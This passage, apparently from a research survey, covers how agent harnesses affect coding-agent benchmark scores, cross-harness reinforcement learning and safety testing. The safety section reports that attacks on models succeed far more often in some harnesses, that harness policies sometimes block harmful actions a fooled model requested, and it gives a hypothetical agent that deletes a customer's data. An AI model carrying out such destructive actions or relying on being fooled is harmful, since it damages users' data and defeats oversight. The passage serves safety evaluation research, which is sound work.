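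In one example, the agent had to rebuild jq, a data-processing program, by running the original and observing what it did. With the plain harness, it ran the original 133 times and its version passed 25% of the tests. With the full set of additions, it ran the original only 43 times and its version passed 68%.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among the three Claude models, this held for the easier GAIA questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The tool problem affects these figures too, but they fit the results of Hu and colleagues reasonably well. Strong models seem to benefit from the harness mainly on tasks that are hard for them.

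Wang and Huang argue in *Mingbird* (2026) that a harness for small models has to supply control that larger models supply themselves, such as noticing that a file the model reported as finished doesn't exist. If so, the harness would affect results less as models get larger. In November 2026 they tested the idea with five harnesses, 18 tasks and four models small enough to run on a home graphics card. A program scored the files each run left behind.

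| Parameters | Mingbird | pi | OpenCode | goose | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.664 | 0.172 | 0.112 | 0.186 | 0.012 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.295 | 0.372 | 0.029 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.000 | 0.262 | 0.279 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.968 | 0.893 | 0.632 | 0.718 | 0.150 |

The results give mixed evidence on whether the harness matters less with larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, Mingbird's lead over its best rival falls from 0.478 to 0.075, but the gap between the best and worst harnesses grows from 0.653 to 0.819.

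Wang and Huang conclude that their data can't settle the question. The best rival improves quickly, which narrows the lead. The worst harness, mini-SWE-agent, stays near zero because small models often fail to follow its reply format, so the gap to it widens as the others improve. With the largest model, Mingbird and goose both have perfect scores on 8 of the 18 tasks, so neither can lead on those. The 3.7-billion-parameter model also belongs to a different family from the rest.

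The evidence for the large gaps is stronger than the evidence for any trend. However, Mingbird's developers designed the tasks, and Mingbird's score with the smallest model fell to 0.503 and 0.431 when they repeated the same setup. The logs of one task show how a harness can make such a difference. With pi, the smallest model sent the same failing command 273 times until the context window was full. Mingbird blocked the repeated call and shortened the conversation, and the same model finished the task with a score of 0.786.

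### Models trained inside a loop

Training makes the division between the model and the harness less clear than this report has so far suggested. Developers now often train models by reinforcement learning inside an agent loop. The model attempts tasks in a harness, a program checks the results, and training makes the actions in successful runs more likely.

*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method whose training objective covers only the tokens the model wrote. Tool results are part of the preceding history, but the model gets no reward or penalty for predicting them. It learns what to write after seeing results in the format the harness uses.

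The method compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt has a reward *r* of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and its actions become more or less likely according to

```
advantage = (r − μ) / σ
```

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (A small constant prevents division by zero.) Suppose the model succeeds twice in harness A and fails twice in harness B. If each harness forms its own group, every reward equals the mean and all the advantages are zero. If the four attempts form one group, *μ* and *σ* are both 0.5, so the attempts in A get +1 and those in B get −1. Training then favours what the model did in A, even if it worked only because of A's tools.

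Le and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in both ways on stored runs from four harnesses. Its average success rate in those harnesses rose by 0.48 points with separate groups and 0.77 with shared ones. In a harness it hadn't trained in, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points. None of the gains was clearly different from zero, and the best and worst of the four harnesses were 7.13 points apart. The training was modest, with 183 tasks, and the model solved fewer than one problem in ten, so larger efforts may well achieve more.

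*OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports larger gains. Training in a harness called ZeroClaw raised a model's score there from 32.5 to 46.0, an increase of 42%. In two harnesses the model had never used, its score rose from 11.4 to 14.7 (29%) and from 12.2 to 16.8 (38%). These gains are much smaller than the ZeroClaw gain in points, but closer to it as a proportion of the starting score.

Other models transfer badly between harnesses. *DCAS* (2026) tested several models that developers had fine-tuned for programming, and each did worse in at least one harness it hadn't been trained in. One scored 49.7% in OpenHands but 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Another scored 52.6% in OpenHands but 8.4% in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode couldn't parse its tool calls. The original models varied less between harnesses, so the dependence on particular harnesses seems to come from the fine-tuning. *Orchard* (2026) describes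 a model that produced no valid output in any harness but its own.

The type of training may affect how well a model works in an unfamiliar harness. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a model trained to imitate recorded runs made valid submissions in 17.7% of cases in such a harness, while a version trained by reinforcement learning did so in 83.9%.

Varied training data probably helps as well. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model performs well across several harnesses and attributes this to training data that includes many different tools and formats. However, the report doesn't compare the model with a version trained on less varied data, and *DCAS* found that a model trained on mixed formats still depended on the conventions of its training harnesses.

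A model may score low in a new harness because it can't do the task, because the harness is poor, or because the two are mismatched, even if each works well in other pairings. Running every model in the same neutral harness doesn't remove the influence of harnesses from the comparison, because each model's weights still contain habits from the loop it trained in.

### Safety tests

The same ambiguity affects tests of whether a model behaves safely. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 54.7% of the time in the OpenClaw harness and 12.6% of the time in the Nanobot harness. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw. In most configurations the agents completed their tasks well, so task success rates did not reveal unsafe behaviour.

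*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) seems to conflict with this result. It compares six models that answered safety questions directly and through three harnesses. Starace summarizes the results as showing that the harness made little difference once the evaluation format was the same. Changing the harness often changes the form of the questions and answers too, so the effects of harness and format are easy to confuse. But the two results are compatible if harnesses matter mainly through the actions they allow, since a model that answers a question through a harness has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can install software or change files.

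*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives reasons to expect an agent's actions to differ from its model's answers. A model in an agent receives much longer and more complicated inputs than a model answering a questionnaire, produces actions instead of answers, and interacts with an environment that responds. Its internal processing may also differ. For example, a model might answer "never" to a short, clear question about whether it would delete a customer's data. In an agent, the same decision might come up after 200 messages as a command to clean a folder. The paper describes both its reasoning and its evidence as preliminary.

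*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared scientific agents with the models inside them and found differences in safety large enough that testing the model can't replace testing the agent. It recommends testing the bare model as well, to tell whether a weakness was already in the model or appeared with the harness. It could not determine which parts of the harness were responsible for the differences.

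A low rate of successful attacks can also have two different causes. The model may have ignored the attacker's instruction, or it may have requested the harmful action and the harness refused it. In Costa and colleagues' tests, policies in the harness stopped attacks that had fooled the model. If a developer moved that model to a harness without those policies, the same attacks could succeed. Developers could see this risk in advance if safety reports listed the calls the harness refused as well as the harm that occurred.
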